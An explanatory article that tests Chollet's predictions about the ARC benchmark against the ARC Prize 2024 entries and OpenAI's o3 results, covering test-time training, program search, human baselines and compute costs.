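# Did ARC Prize 2024 Confirm Chollet's Prediction That ARC Resists Current AI Methods?

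## What Chollet predicted and how ARC tests it

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. The solver must work out the rule behind each puzzle from a few solved examples. Chollet wanted to test whether a machine can handle a problem that neither it nor its makers have prepared for, and he argued that the AI methods of the time could not. In June 2024, he and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize 2024, a contest with a little over $1 million in prizes for systems that solve the puzzles. The best entries scored 53.5% and 55.5% against a target of 85%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that ran the contest. Weeks later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a related set of puzzles.

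Chollet made several predictions between 2019 and 2024, and those results could confirm some but not others.

### The puzzles

An ARC task consists of demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and its correct output grid, and a test input for which the solver must construct the output. In the invented task below, digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test
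Input     . 2 .      3 . .      . . 5      8 . 6
          . . .      . . 4      . . .      . . .
          . . .      . . .      . . 1      8 . .
```

Output    . . .      . . .      . . .        ?
          . . .      . . .      . . 5
          . 2 .      3 . 4      . . 1
```

Pair 1 fits the rule "move the coloured cell down two rows", but in pair 2 the 4 moves down only one row, so the rule might be that every coloured cell goes to the bottom. In pair 3 the bottom cell already holds a 1, and the 5 stops on top of it. Coloured cells therefore fall until they reach the bottom row or another coloured cell, and the test output has an 8 in the bottom left corner, another 8 directly above it and a 6 in the bottom right corner.

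Real ARC tasks are usually bigger. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task and describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The solver must choose the output grid's dimensions and contents, and a single wrong cell fails the attempt. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, but the 2024 contest allowed two. Under his 2019 rules, a system's score is the share of tasks it solves.

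No ARC task requires language or facts about the world. Solvers need Core Knowledge, the psychologists' term for concepts that people share from early childhood, such as counting, symmetry, inside and outside, and the way objects persist and collide. Children typically have it before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the following year's contest. In the interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), however, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that people recognise a line bouncing off a wall partly because they have played games like Pong. Chollet counted bouncing as basic physics.

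ARC has 400 training tasks and three evaluation sets. The public evaluation set holds 400 harder tasks, which have been on the code-sharing site GitHub for years, so language models may well have seen them in training. The private set, which decided the contest, holds 100 tasks that the organisers keep hidden and run offline. The semi-private set holds another 100 unpublished tasks, which the organisers added in mid-2024 to check scores from commercial models, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), their paper on the successor puzzles. It is only semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its maker's servers. ARC Prize also had anecdotal evidence that people do not find the three sets equally hard, so a score on one does not translate exactly into a score on another. The original puzzles have been called ARC-AGI-1 since the successors appeared.

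### Skill and intelligence

ARC's design rests on a distinction between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a given task. Intelligence, as Chollet defined it, is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know beforehand. A developer can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by writing the solution into the program or adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in storage. With unlimited data, it could master any video game and still hardly generalise at all. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in their October talk *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, because only the company can connect places that have no road yet. ARC is designed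 to prevent developers from raising scores through built-in solutions or extra data, so every task has a new rule and the tasks that decide the result are hidden.

### Five claims

The scaling claim is closest to the popular idea that ARC resists AI. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem "approachable by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)", which trains many-layered neural networks on data. He gave two reasons: ARC provides only a few examples of each rule, and the evaluation tasks do not appear in the training set. By June 2024 he was focusing on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text. He told Patel that an LLM is a "big interpolative memory", and argued that a bigger one stores more patterns and so has more skill, but no more intelligence. He was talking about static inference, in which the model's weights stay fixed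 and the user takes its answer, so his 2024 claim is that larger LLMs used this way will not solve ARC.

On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Knoop also made forecasts with dates, which together form the timing claim. Patel asked whether the biggest LLM a year later might reach 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but immediately added, "I'm not saying it's not going to happen." Knoop did not expect anyone to reach 85% in that year's contest, and his prior was that "ARC is going to take years to solve". Chollet's answer covers any LLM on any amount of hardware for twelve months, while Knoop's prediction about the prize covers only entries within the contest's limits, and only until November.

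A third claim, the method claim, is about what a solution will look like. Chollet's 2019 paper sketches a form of program search that starts with a small programming language whose commands are grid operations. The solver uses this language to generate candidate programs, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into its output, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and submits the answers of the top three. Chollet predicted that the winners of the first ARC contest, in 2020, would use program search. Knoop and Chollet reported that they all did, and that the best of them scored 19% by brute force.

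By 2024 Chollet expected a solution to combine program search with deep learning. Program search can find a general rule from two or three examples, but the number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer. Deep learning finds good solutions with little computation but needs masses of data. Chollet's proposal to Patel was a program search in which neural networks suggest which step to try next and judge whether a half-built program looks promising. He compared it to chess, where players use intuition to pick out the few moves worth calculating. In October he said he strongly believed that a solution built on these ideas would come "within a few years".

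Chollet hoped that ARC could not be solved by a shortcut, but he conceded in 2019 that with only 1,000 tasks, the concepts might overlap enough for some unintelligent strategy to succeed. He planned public competitions to find any such strategy, because "if a shortcut exists, it should arise quickly in a competition setting". He told Patel that someone could write hundreds of thousands of ARC-like tasks by hand, use a computer to turn them into hundreds of millions, and train a model on them all until the training tasks overlap with the hidden ones. Chollet called this cheating, and said that with enough scale it would always work. He considered it legitimate to let a language model write and run code, or to do some training on ARC-like material to convey Core Knowledge, although "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks to do this". He didn't say how many tasks it takes for training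 to go from teaching the basics to anticipating the test, so many cases between the two are unclear.

The validity claim, also from 2019, is the most ambitious. Chollet proposed that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI with a handful of demonstrations, for a wide range of tasks that normally demand human-like intelligence. He reasoned that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other mental work, and that such a solver would start from the same Core Knowledge as people do. The first reason is weak by his own logic, because elsewhere in the paper he points out that chess skill indicates intelligence only in a person, who had to acquire it by general means, and not in a machine. He called his claims "highly speculative" and allowed that they "may well prove fully incorrect".

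The version he gave Patel was more guarded. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model meets something truly novel and adapts on the fly. Chollet uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that acquires new skills efficiently. Asked whether a model reaching 80% on ARC would put AI on track for AGI, he replied, "Quite possibly, yes", as long as its training had not explicitly tried to anticipate the test set.

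### The contest and its limits

ARC Prize 2024 ran on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, from 11 June to 10 November. *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' technical report (Chollet et al., 2024), lists a grand prize of $600,000 for reaching 85% on the private set. At the launch, Knoop had told Patel that the prize was $500,000 and that they would raise it if ARC was still unsolved after three months. To collect any money, a team had to publish its method and code for anyone to reuse.

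Each entry could use one P100, an ageing graphics processor, for 12 hours, or about seven minutes for each of the 100 tasks. It had no internet access. In a 12 June post replying to critics, ARC Prize (2024) gave efficiency as the main reason for limiting computing power, because with unlimited computing power, brute force could substitute for intelligence. The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and leaks.

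Under these rules, a low score in the main contest is weak evidence about the scaling claim, because the largest commercial models run on their makers' servers and nobody could enter one. Patel noted that frontier models were about a thousand times bigger than the 240-million-parameter model behind the best result of the time, and Chollet agreed that what the biggest model could do on ARC was an open question. The organisers partly filled this gap with a second leaderboard, described in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. It offered no prizes and allowed internet access, with a cap on cost in place of the hardware limits. Entrants ran their systems on the public evaluation set, and the organisers checked the results against the semi-private set.

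### Where the 85% came from

At the launch, Knoop told Patel that 85% was the lower bound of the human average, and Chollet said that average people had scored "about 85". The number goes back to an experiment with 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the workers solved 83.8% of the ARC tasks they were given within three attempts. But the experiment used only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set, and left out any with an output grid larger than 15 by 15.

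In a post one day after the launch, ARC Prize conceded that it had wrongly presented 85% as average human performance on the public evaluation set, and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered 95% to 100% but chose 85%, partly because of the published research and partly to allow for flaws in the puzzles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the Mechanical Turk figure was probably too high for the harder sets.

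In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people and had about ten to twelve of them attempt each of the 800 public ARC tasks.

| Study | Tasks | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 training tasks | not reported | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 training tasks | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 public evaluation tasks | 60.2% | 64.2% |

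With two attempts per task, as in the contest, participants' average score on the public evaluation set was about 25 points below the 85% bar. About a quarter of the participants on that set dropped out early, so LeGris and colleagues also estimated how much this could have affected the average. It would have been 52.4% if the dropouts had failed every task they skipped and 65.4% if they had solved them all, both still far below 85%.

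The crowd-worker average is only one measure of human performance. Each H-ARC participant saw only a few tasks, but 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person who tried them. Chollet and colleagues reported that the two people who tested the private set for the organisers scored 97% and 98%. The bar is therefore well above the typical crowd worker's score but well below the scores of these two testers. None of these studies tested a broad sample of people on the private set, so it is unclear whether a contest score of 55% is below ordinary human performance, or by how much.

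### What counts as a current method

Chollet's words support both a narrow and a broad reading of the claim that current methods cannot solve ARC. On the narrow reading, the claim covers large models used by static inference. Chollet made this distinction when he discussed Jack Cole, whose team held the record in June 2024. Cole used test-time training, in which his system briefly retrained a copy of a language model on each puzzle's demonstration pairs. Chollet told Patel that such a system scores 1% or 2% without this step, but that the approach was "working extremely well" with it.

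Four months later the claim sounded much broader. Knoop and Chollet opened the published version of their talk by stating that deep learning "is not enough to beat ARC Prize", and Chollet called the inability to adapt an intrinsic limitation "of all deep learning". Knoop listed OpenAI's new model, o1, among the systems that could not beat ARC. o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it already goes beyond static inference in the simple sense.

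Cole's system is a neural network trained by standard deep learning methods, so a winning score from it would count against the broad reading but not the narrow one. Chollet also described the retraining step as "effectively a form of program synthesis", the automatic construction of programs. Under that description, the same score would also support the method claim, and it becomes hard to say what kind of winning entry could have counted against that claim.

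## How the 2024 entries reached 53 to 55 percent, and what that showed

Before ARC Prize 2024, the best score on the private set was 33%. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, had set that record in 2023 and raised it to 55.5% during the contest, the highest score among 1,430 teams. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible for a prize, so first place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The table compares the leading private-set scores with those from the second leaderboard, using figures from Chollet and colleagues' December 2024 report.

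| Entry | Method | Task set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | test-time training | private | 55.5% |
| the ARChitects | test-time training | private | 53.5% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | test-time training and program search | private | 40% |
| alijs | brute-force program search | private | 40% |
| Jeremy Berman | program search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | semi-private | 53.6% |
| MIT and Cornell | test-time training and program search | semi-private | 47.5% |
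| Ryan Greenblatt | program search with GPT-4o | semi-private | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | direct prompting | semi-private | 14% |
| GPT-4o | direct prompting | semi-private | 5% |

Entrants on the second leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, while a contest entry had about $10 worth of computing power. Chollet and colleagues were surprised that the top scores were still so close, and suggested that beating ARC may not require massive computing power.

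With only 100 tasks, luck affects the scores. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and a system would solve a share p of that pool, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 5 percentage points for p = 0.55. The 2-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects is too small to show which system was better. Both scores are about six standard errors below the 85% target, so an unlucky choice of tasks cannot explain the shortfall.

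### Test-time training

In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) explain that their team, the ARChitects, started from an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary of tokens, the units a model reads and writes, from more than 120,000 to 64. Each grid cell then had its own token, so neighbouring digits could not be merged into one.

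Next they fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on narrower material. For the experiments in their paper, they used only RE-ARC, a program that generates endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks but no new rules. They avoided other collections of ARC-like puzzles because those might contain the rules of evaluation tasks.

The model then retrains on each new task. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), the MIT half of the joint entry, describe one way to do this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. If a task has three demonstration pairs, their system hides the output of one and uses the other two as examples, which gives it a small puzzle with a known answer. It repeats this for the other two pairs. It then makes more puzzles from these by rotating or flipping all the grids, swapping colours and reordering the pairs. For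 instance, rotating the falling-cells task from the previous section a quarter turn clockwise gives a task in which cells slide to the left.

The system trains a copy of the model on up to 250 such puzzles, answers the real test input, and starts again from the original model for the next task. To save computing power, it adjusts only a small add-on to the network. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests with a smaller model on 80 public tasks, the system solved 55% fewer tasks without the rotations and recolourings, and 24% fewer when all tasks shared one add-on. The ARChitects' version of this step took 51 seconds per task on a consumer graphics card.

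The last step is to choose two answers. The ARChitects' system shows the model 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the task and builds output grids token by token, dropping any partial grid whose probability falls below 9%. This leaves about nine candidates per task. The system then scores each candidate grid s for task p under 16 transformations φ:

score(s) = P(φ₁(s) | φ₁(p)) × … × P(φ₁₆(s) | φ₁₆(p))

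Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the transformed grid, given the transformed task. Multiplying the probabilities penalises a grid that scores low in even one orientation. Suppose a wrong grid gets probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05 in two orientations, while the right one gets 0.30 in both. The wrong grid has the higher average (0.325 against 0.30) but the lower product (0.03 against 0.09). On the public evaluation set, choosing by product solved 71.6% of tasks, while choosing by average solved 66.6%.

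| The ARChitects' 8-billion-parameter model | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, weights fixed | 18.3% |
| With retraining on each task | 44.5% |
| With answers from 16 versions of the task | 62.5% |
| With product scoring | 67.6% |
| With the search for likely grids | 71.6% |

Akyürek and colleagues also scored 18.3% with a fixed model, and 47.1% after adding retraining and voting. But scores on the public set probably overstate these systems' ability. The ARChitects' approach scored 53.5% on the private set, and the joint MIT and Cornell entry fell from 62.8% on the public set to 47.5% on the semi-private one. The organisers' rule was to treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system has adapted to the tasks its makers could see. Differences in difficulty between the sets may explain some of the drop.

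Cole and Osman (2025) of MindsAI report in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* that their main model scored 5% on the private set when it answered directly, 13% when it voted over transformed versions of each task, and 39% when it was also retrained.

Chollet and colleagues report that no system predicting grids by static inference scored above 11%. That exact ceiling is doubtful, since their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%, though on the semi-private set. Cole and Osman reached 18% on the private set using a larger model with fixed weights, though their method voted over transformed tasks and may not count as static inference. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the Cornell half of the joint entry, reports 29.1% for a fixed model on the public set. Where these teams measured retraining separately, it added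 7 to 26 points.

All of these fixed models scored far below 85%, as the scaling claim predicts. But size did help. Without voting or retraining, Cole and Osman's large model scored 10%, while a small one with similar training scored 0%. Nobody in the contest could test how far that trend continues. When prompted directly, GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public set, half as many puzzles as the ARChitects' much smaller model solved after fine-tuning on ARC puzzles. This is evidence that general-purpose training was not enough at the scale of 2024.

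### Program search

GPT-4o did much better when it wrote programs. Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, describes his method in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He gave the model each task as an image and as text, with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning, and asked it to work out the rule and write it as a Python program. He collected about 5,000 programs per task and ran them on the demonstration pairs. He then picked the 12 most promising programs that failed, showed GPT-4o their outputs, and collected about 3,000 corrected versions. He chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every pair.

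This solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks that Greenblatt had not used in development, with three attempts per task, or 48% with two. The organisers verified his entry at 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. He had said he would submit a version that generated fewer programs.

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points to the score, and that the round of corrections raised it from 37% to 50%. He also found that GPT-4o often misread the grids and could not reliably extract colours from images larger than 12 by 12 cells. Its 5% score under direct prompting is therefore partly due to errors in reading the grids.

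*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) extends the correction step into a form of evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of programs, and the system ranks them by how many demonstration pairs they solve and then by how many cells they get right. The system puts the best programs into new prompts to get improved versions, for up to four generations and 500 programs per task. The surviving programs might all solve the same two pairs and fail the third, so Berman also used prompts that combined several programs and included, for each pair, at least one program that solved it, if one existed.

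To check whether using several generations helped, Berman gave the model 200 calls per task on 60 training tasks. A single generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks, and four generations of 50 solved 45. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, though Berman took it as confirmation. The rise from Claude's 14% under direct prompting to 53.6% is better evidence that the whole procedure works.

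Program search can reject programs that fail on the demonstration pairs, a check that test-time training lacks. Li and colleagues trained the same network on the same synthetic puzzles in two ways, once to write programs and once to predict grids, and found that the two versions mostly solved different tasks. Writing programs worked better for counting and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. A system that tried programs first and fell back on direct prediction solved 54.4% of the public set, although neither method alone reached 40%.

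### Had anyone found the solution?

Chollet and Knoop treated the unclaimed prize as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The result supports only the narrower conclusion that no entrant had a system that could reach 85% within the contest's hardware limits. Larger systems could not enter, and the second leaderboard offered no prize money. Five months was also a short time to rule out a solution when the best score had just risen by 22 points.

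An estimate in the organisers' own report fits poorly with their conclusion. Chollet and colleagues wrote that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating, testing and correcting about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. That is almost 14 doublings from his 8,000 programs, and at 3 points per doubling it would raise his score from 43% to about 84%. Greenblatt expected the trend to break down within ten doublings, so the estimate is uncertain. If it is right, however, a solution already existed but was too expensive to use. The organisers could answer that ARC is meant to reward efficiency, but then five months without a winner is evidence only about cheap solutions.

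### Did deep learning succeed?

Cole and Osman draw almost the opposite lesson from the contest. They see deep learning as a network plus an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, and say that critics who test a frozen network leave out half of it. They argue that deep learning can form the new abstractions each puzzle requires if the optimiser runs at test time. They report that their best private-set score in 2024 was 58%, slightly above the official 55.5%.

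This is a good argument against the broad reading of Chollet's claim but not against the narrow one. Chollet had already praised Cole's test-time training in June, and his estimate of 1% or 2% without it is close to the 5% that Cole and Osman later reported for their frozen model. The 55.5% score also didn't refute the October statement that deep learning "is not enough to beat ARC Prize", because the target was 85%.

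Cole and Osman's case is also weaker because their system was trained heavily on similar puzzles. MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation set and on large amounts of synthetic data, and they call substantial training on ARC puzzles indispensable. With retraining, their fully trained model scored 39%, while a larger model trained on about a tenth of the data scored 26%. They argue that training on ARC puzzles teaches the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example pair. They report no experiment that separates such habits from familiarity with particular rules.

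Li and colleagues used language models to recombine 160 handwritten programs into 200,000 synthetic puzzles, and later enlarged the collection to 400,000 with material from other sources. Training on the larger collection raised their fixed model's public-set score from 19.3% to 29.1%. In Chollet's terms, the model gained skill from the extra data but became no better at adapting. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell suggested that the 2024 results might be called "the bitter lesson of ARC". The phrase alludes to Rich Sutton's argument that large amounts of data and computation are a better route to general AI than built-in knowledge.

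Practice cannot explain everything, though. Retraining alone raised the ARChitects' model from 18.3% to 44.5%, with the same stored knowledge before and after. The model had practised on only 400 rules, all from the public training set. This is far from the hundreds of millions of puzzles in Chollet's example of cheating, although RE-ARC can generate any number of examples of those rules. Most plausibly, retraining really does adapt a model to a task, and it works best when the model already knows the kinds of rules ARC uses. The teams had different training budgets, so comparing them cannot settle how much practice and retraining each contribute. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) addresses this problem with a controlled study of two later systems.

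### Did the winners combine deep learning with program search?

Chollet and his fellow organisers saw support for his claim about method in the results. They wrote that all the top entries, including the ARChitects', combined direct prediction with program search. But as Franzen and colleagues describe the ARChitects' method, one language model predicts output grids, and the search runs over possible grids, not programs. Cole and Osman also predicted grids directly, after finding in early trials that writing code worked less well.

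One could still count test-time training as a kind of program search, as Chollet had done in June. According to the December report, program search builds long combinations from a few generic commands, while retraining makes shallow combinations of the many specialised functions already stored in a network. Akyürek and colleagues have some evidence that the two are similar. Li and colleagues' direct-prediction model solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program-writing model could solve, and 73.5% after retraining with the MIT team's method. However, a model that solves more tasks will overlap more with any other solver, so the rise does not show that the two work in the same way.

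Berman's entry supports the method claim more clearly, since it used a neural network to propose programs and tested them on the demonstration pairs. Yet the brute-force entry by alijs scored 40% in the main contest, close to Greenblatt's 43%, and Chollet and colleagues conceded that guided search did not yet decisively beat unguided search. Nobody had yet tried using specialised networks to guide each branching decision in the search, an approach the organisers expected to perform well.

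### Do language models learn from the prompt?

Greenblatt used his result to dispute Chollet's view that a language model with fixed weights learns nothing from a new task. He argued that language models do sometimes learn while they run, because scoring around 50% on ARC requires some learning on each task, and picking from a few thousand programs is not itself learning.

The arithmetic supports his view. Choosing one program out of 6,000 supplies at most about 13 bits of information (2¹³ is 8,192), far too little to specify a working program from scratch, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right rule by using the demonstration pairs in its prompt. Greenblatt's verified score was no lower on the unpublished semi-private tasks than on the public ones, which were online, so GPT-4o probably wasn't just remembering the answers.

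In a reply that readers quoted beneath the post, Chollet said that generating many programs and checking each one is program synthesis, with the language model guiding the search to the right area. That describes the whole system correctly and fits the method claim, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the right area. Greenblatt concluded only that GPT-4o learns within a prompt, though much less competently than a person. His result does not contradict the scaling claim either, because he used thousands of samples and a program checker instead of taking the model's direct answer.

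### Flaws in the private set

The private set had not changed since 2019, and brute-force program search could solve many of its tasks. The best single entry in the 2020 contest scored about 20%, but teams using some form of this method together solved 49% of the tasks. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of the set carries no useful signal about general intelligence. The winning scores in 2024 were only about 5 points above the combined 2020 result.

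The comparison is a little unfair to the 2024 teams. Counting every task that any team solved gives the combined field as many attempts as it had entries, whereas each entrant has only two and must decide which answers to submit. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries reached 81% on the private set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. If this ensemble also benefited from extra attempts, a single system could not have achieved 81% under the rules. Even so, low-compute methods could together solve most of the hidden tasks by then, and the set had little room left to show that another approach was better.

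Reuse of the hidden tasks was another problem. Four contests had used the same 100 tasks, and the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores back to entrants. Nobody saw the tasks, but a team that submits several versions of its system and keeps the best one learns a little about them from each score. If a team tries 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average score almost 4 points too high. The organisers did not estimate how much this inflated the 2024 scores. For future contests they proposed two hidden sets, one for the running leaderboard and another for the final result.

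## OpenAI's o3 and the revision of the claim

On 20 December 2024, less than six weeks after the contest closed, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set in a fairly cheap run and 87.5% in a very expensive one. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the same set.

### From GPT-4o to o3

GPT-4o starts writing its answer immediately, while o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, first write a long chain of thought. Given the falling-cells puzzle, such a model might generate the rule that every coloured cell moves down two rows, reject it because it doesn't fit the second pair, and try another. Its weights stay fixed throughout, but it can build on earlier steps because each new token depends on everything it has written so far.

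OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that earned a reward, for instance by reaching a correct answer. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this training helps o1 correct its errors, break hard tasks into parts and change its approach when one fails.

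The gain on ARC was modest at first. o1-preview came out in September 2024 and scored 18% on the semi-private set, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It took 70 hours to complete the 400 public tasks, which GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. Later versions scored higher. In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a post on his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reprinted a list of scores by Knoop that puts o1 at 32% on its high setting and o1 Pro at about 50%. The gains between versions are approximate because the list seems to mix task sets, since its 21% for o1-preview matches the public score.

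In their September post, the organisers described o1 as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. They expected systems like it to keep struggling with problems that require "synthesizing brand new reasoning on the fly", and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. ARC Prize published o3's scores three months later.

### What the scores cost

ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model made six attempts, or samples, at each task in one run and 1,024 in the other.

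| o3 preview, semi-private set | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per task | about $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version. ARC Prize's first figures implied a price of $60 per million tokens. It then switched to the price of o1-pro, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded as $600 per million output tokens. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80. At that price, the large run cost $456,000 for 100 tasks. Contest entries had about $10 of computing power for 100 tasks, or $0.10 per task, so o3 cost roughly 260 times as much per task in the small run and 46,000 times as much in the large one.

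The large run used about 170 times as much computing power as the small run and scored 11.8 points higher. Since log₁₀(170) is about 2.2, o3 gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Greenblatt's gain of 3 points per doubling equals about 10 points per tenfold increase, but he started from a lower score, with more tasks left to solve. Two runs are too few to tell whether o3's gains were steady.

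o3 might not beat the 85% target on a fresh set of similar tasks. Its score of 87.5% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and it cleared the target by only 2.5. It also scored 91.5% on the 400 public evaluation tasks, but those had been online for years.

Passing 85% did not win o3 the prize. The contest had ended, and the money depended on the private set, which o3 could not attempt because it ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also had not published o3's code. Knoop had told Patel in June that if somebody beat ARC privately, the organisers would keep the prize money until someone released a reproducible open-source version. The small run took first place on the second leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000 for 500 tasks. At the later price of $80 per million tokens, the run would have cost about $11,600, which is over the limit.

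### Chollet's reassessment

In his report on the results for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and told readers to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. He kept his view that earlier LLMs store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new program for a new task. He wrote that o3 can do this, and so fixes "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He added that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same scores.

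Chollet denied that o3 was AGI. Even the large run failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find very easy, and he took this as a sign that o3 differs fundamentally from human intelligence.

He also read o3 as support for his claim about method. He treated each chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, and suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains while a second model judges which look promising. He compared this to how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves, and described o3 as "a form of deep learning-guided program search".

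Chollet named two differences between o3 and the system he had proposed. A computer cannot run a chain of thought on the demonstration pairs as it runs a Python program, so another model has to judge the chain and may get it wrong. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. But he said the details of how o3 works were speculative.

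### How o3 seems to work

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler explanation, saying that the o models are still "just" large language models and that more reinforcement learning accounts for o3's lead over o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that o3's reasoning training used about ten times as much computing power as o1's, as a graph in OpenAI's announcement implies. Chollet wrote that o3 proves "architecture is everything". The step from GPT-4o to o1 did take a new kind of training, but by OpenAI's account the step from o1 to o3 came mostly from doing more of it.

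*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes an elaborate selection procedure that OpenAI's engineers built around a version of o1 for a 2024 programming olympiad. The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups, scoring 213 points. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with a much simpler procedure, which took 1,024 samples and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power. o3 had learned to check its own programs, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

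OpenAI reports that such strategies "emerged naturally" from reinforcement learning. This counts against Chollet's belief that o3 relied on human-labelled reasoning, though the experiment was on programming, not ARC, and o3 could run its code.

Lambert rejected the comparison with AlphaZero. He argued that each sample is a single stream of text from one language model, and that o3's final answer is probably the most common one among the samples. ARC Prize's token counts support him. On the semi-private set, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. On the public set, it used about 23,000 tokens per sample in the large run, compared with 46,000 in the small one. If o3 had used the extra computing power to search more deeply, its samples would probably have been longer, but it only produced more of them.

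Voting can explain why more samples helped. Suppose 20% of o3's samples on a task contain the right grid, while several wrong grids appear in 10% to 15% each. With six samples, the right grid has a 26% chance of never appearing (0.8⁶), and when it does appear, it may be no more frequent than a wrong one. With 1,024 samples, the right grid appears about 205 times and the most common wrong grid at most about 154 times, so the right one nearly always wins the vote. More samples would not help on a task where o3 produces a wrong grid more often than the right one.

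A vote does not test anything against the demonstration pairs, so this is not program search as Chollet had described it. In June he had told Patel that "the outer structure is going to be a discrete program search system". In o3 the language model is the outer structure, and any search happens within the text it writes. A looser version of his reading still holds, since a model that proposes rules, checks them and drops those that fail is searching in the ordinary sense. But if the model learned this through reinforcement learning, nobody had to build the search component that made his proposal distinctive.

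### Training on ARC tasks, and the released o3

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. That is 300 of the 400 tasks, as Melanie Mitchell noted in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. Some critics objected that this training made comparisons with untuned models such as GPT-4o unfair.

Their objection to the comparison was reasonable, but the training was allowed. Chollet published those tasks for training, the leading contest teams used them too, and the hidden tasks have different rules. The training also probably doesn't explain most of the score. The ARChitects' fixed model was trained on all 400 tasks and still solved only 18.3% of the public evaluation set, though it was probably much smaller than o3. ARC Prize did not test an untuned version of the preview, so the size of the effect is unknown.

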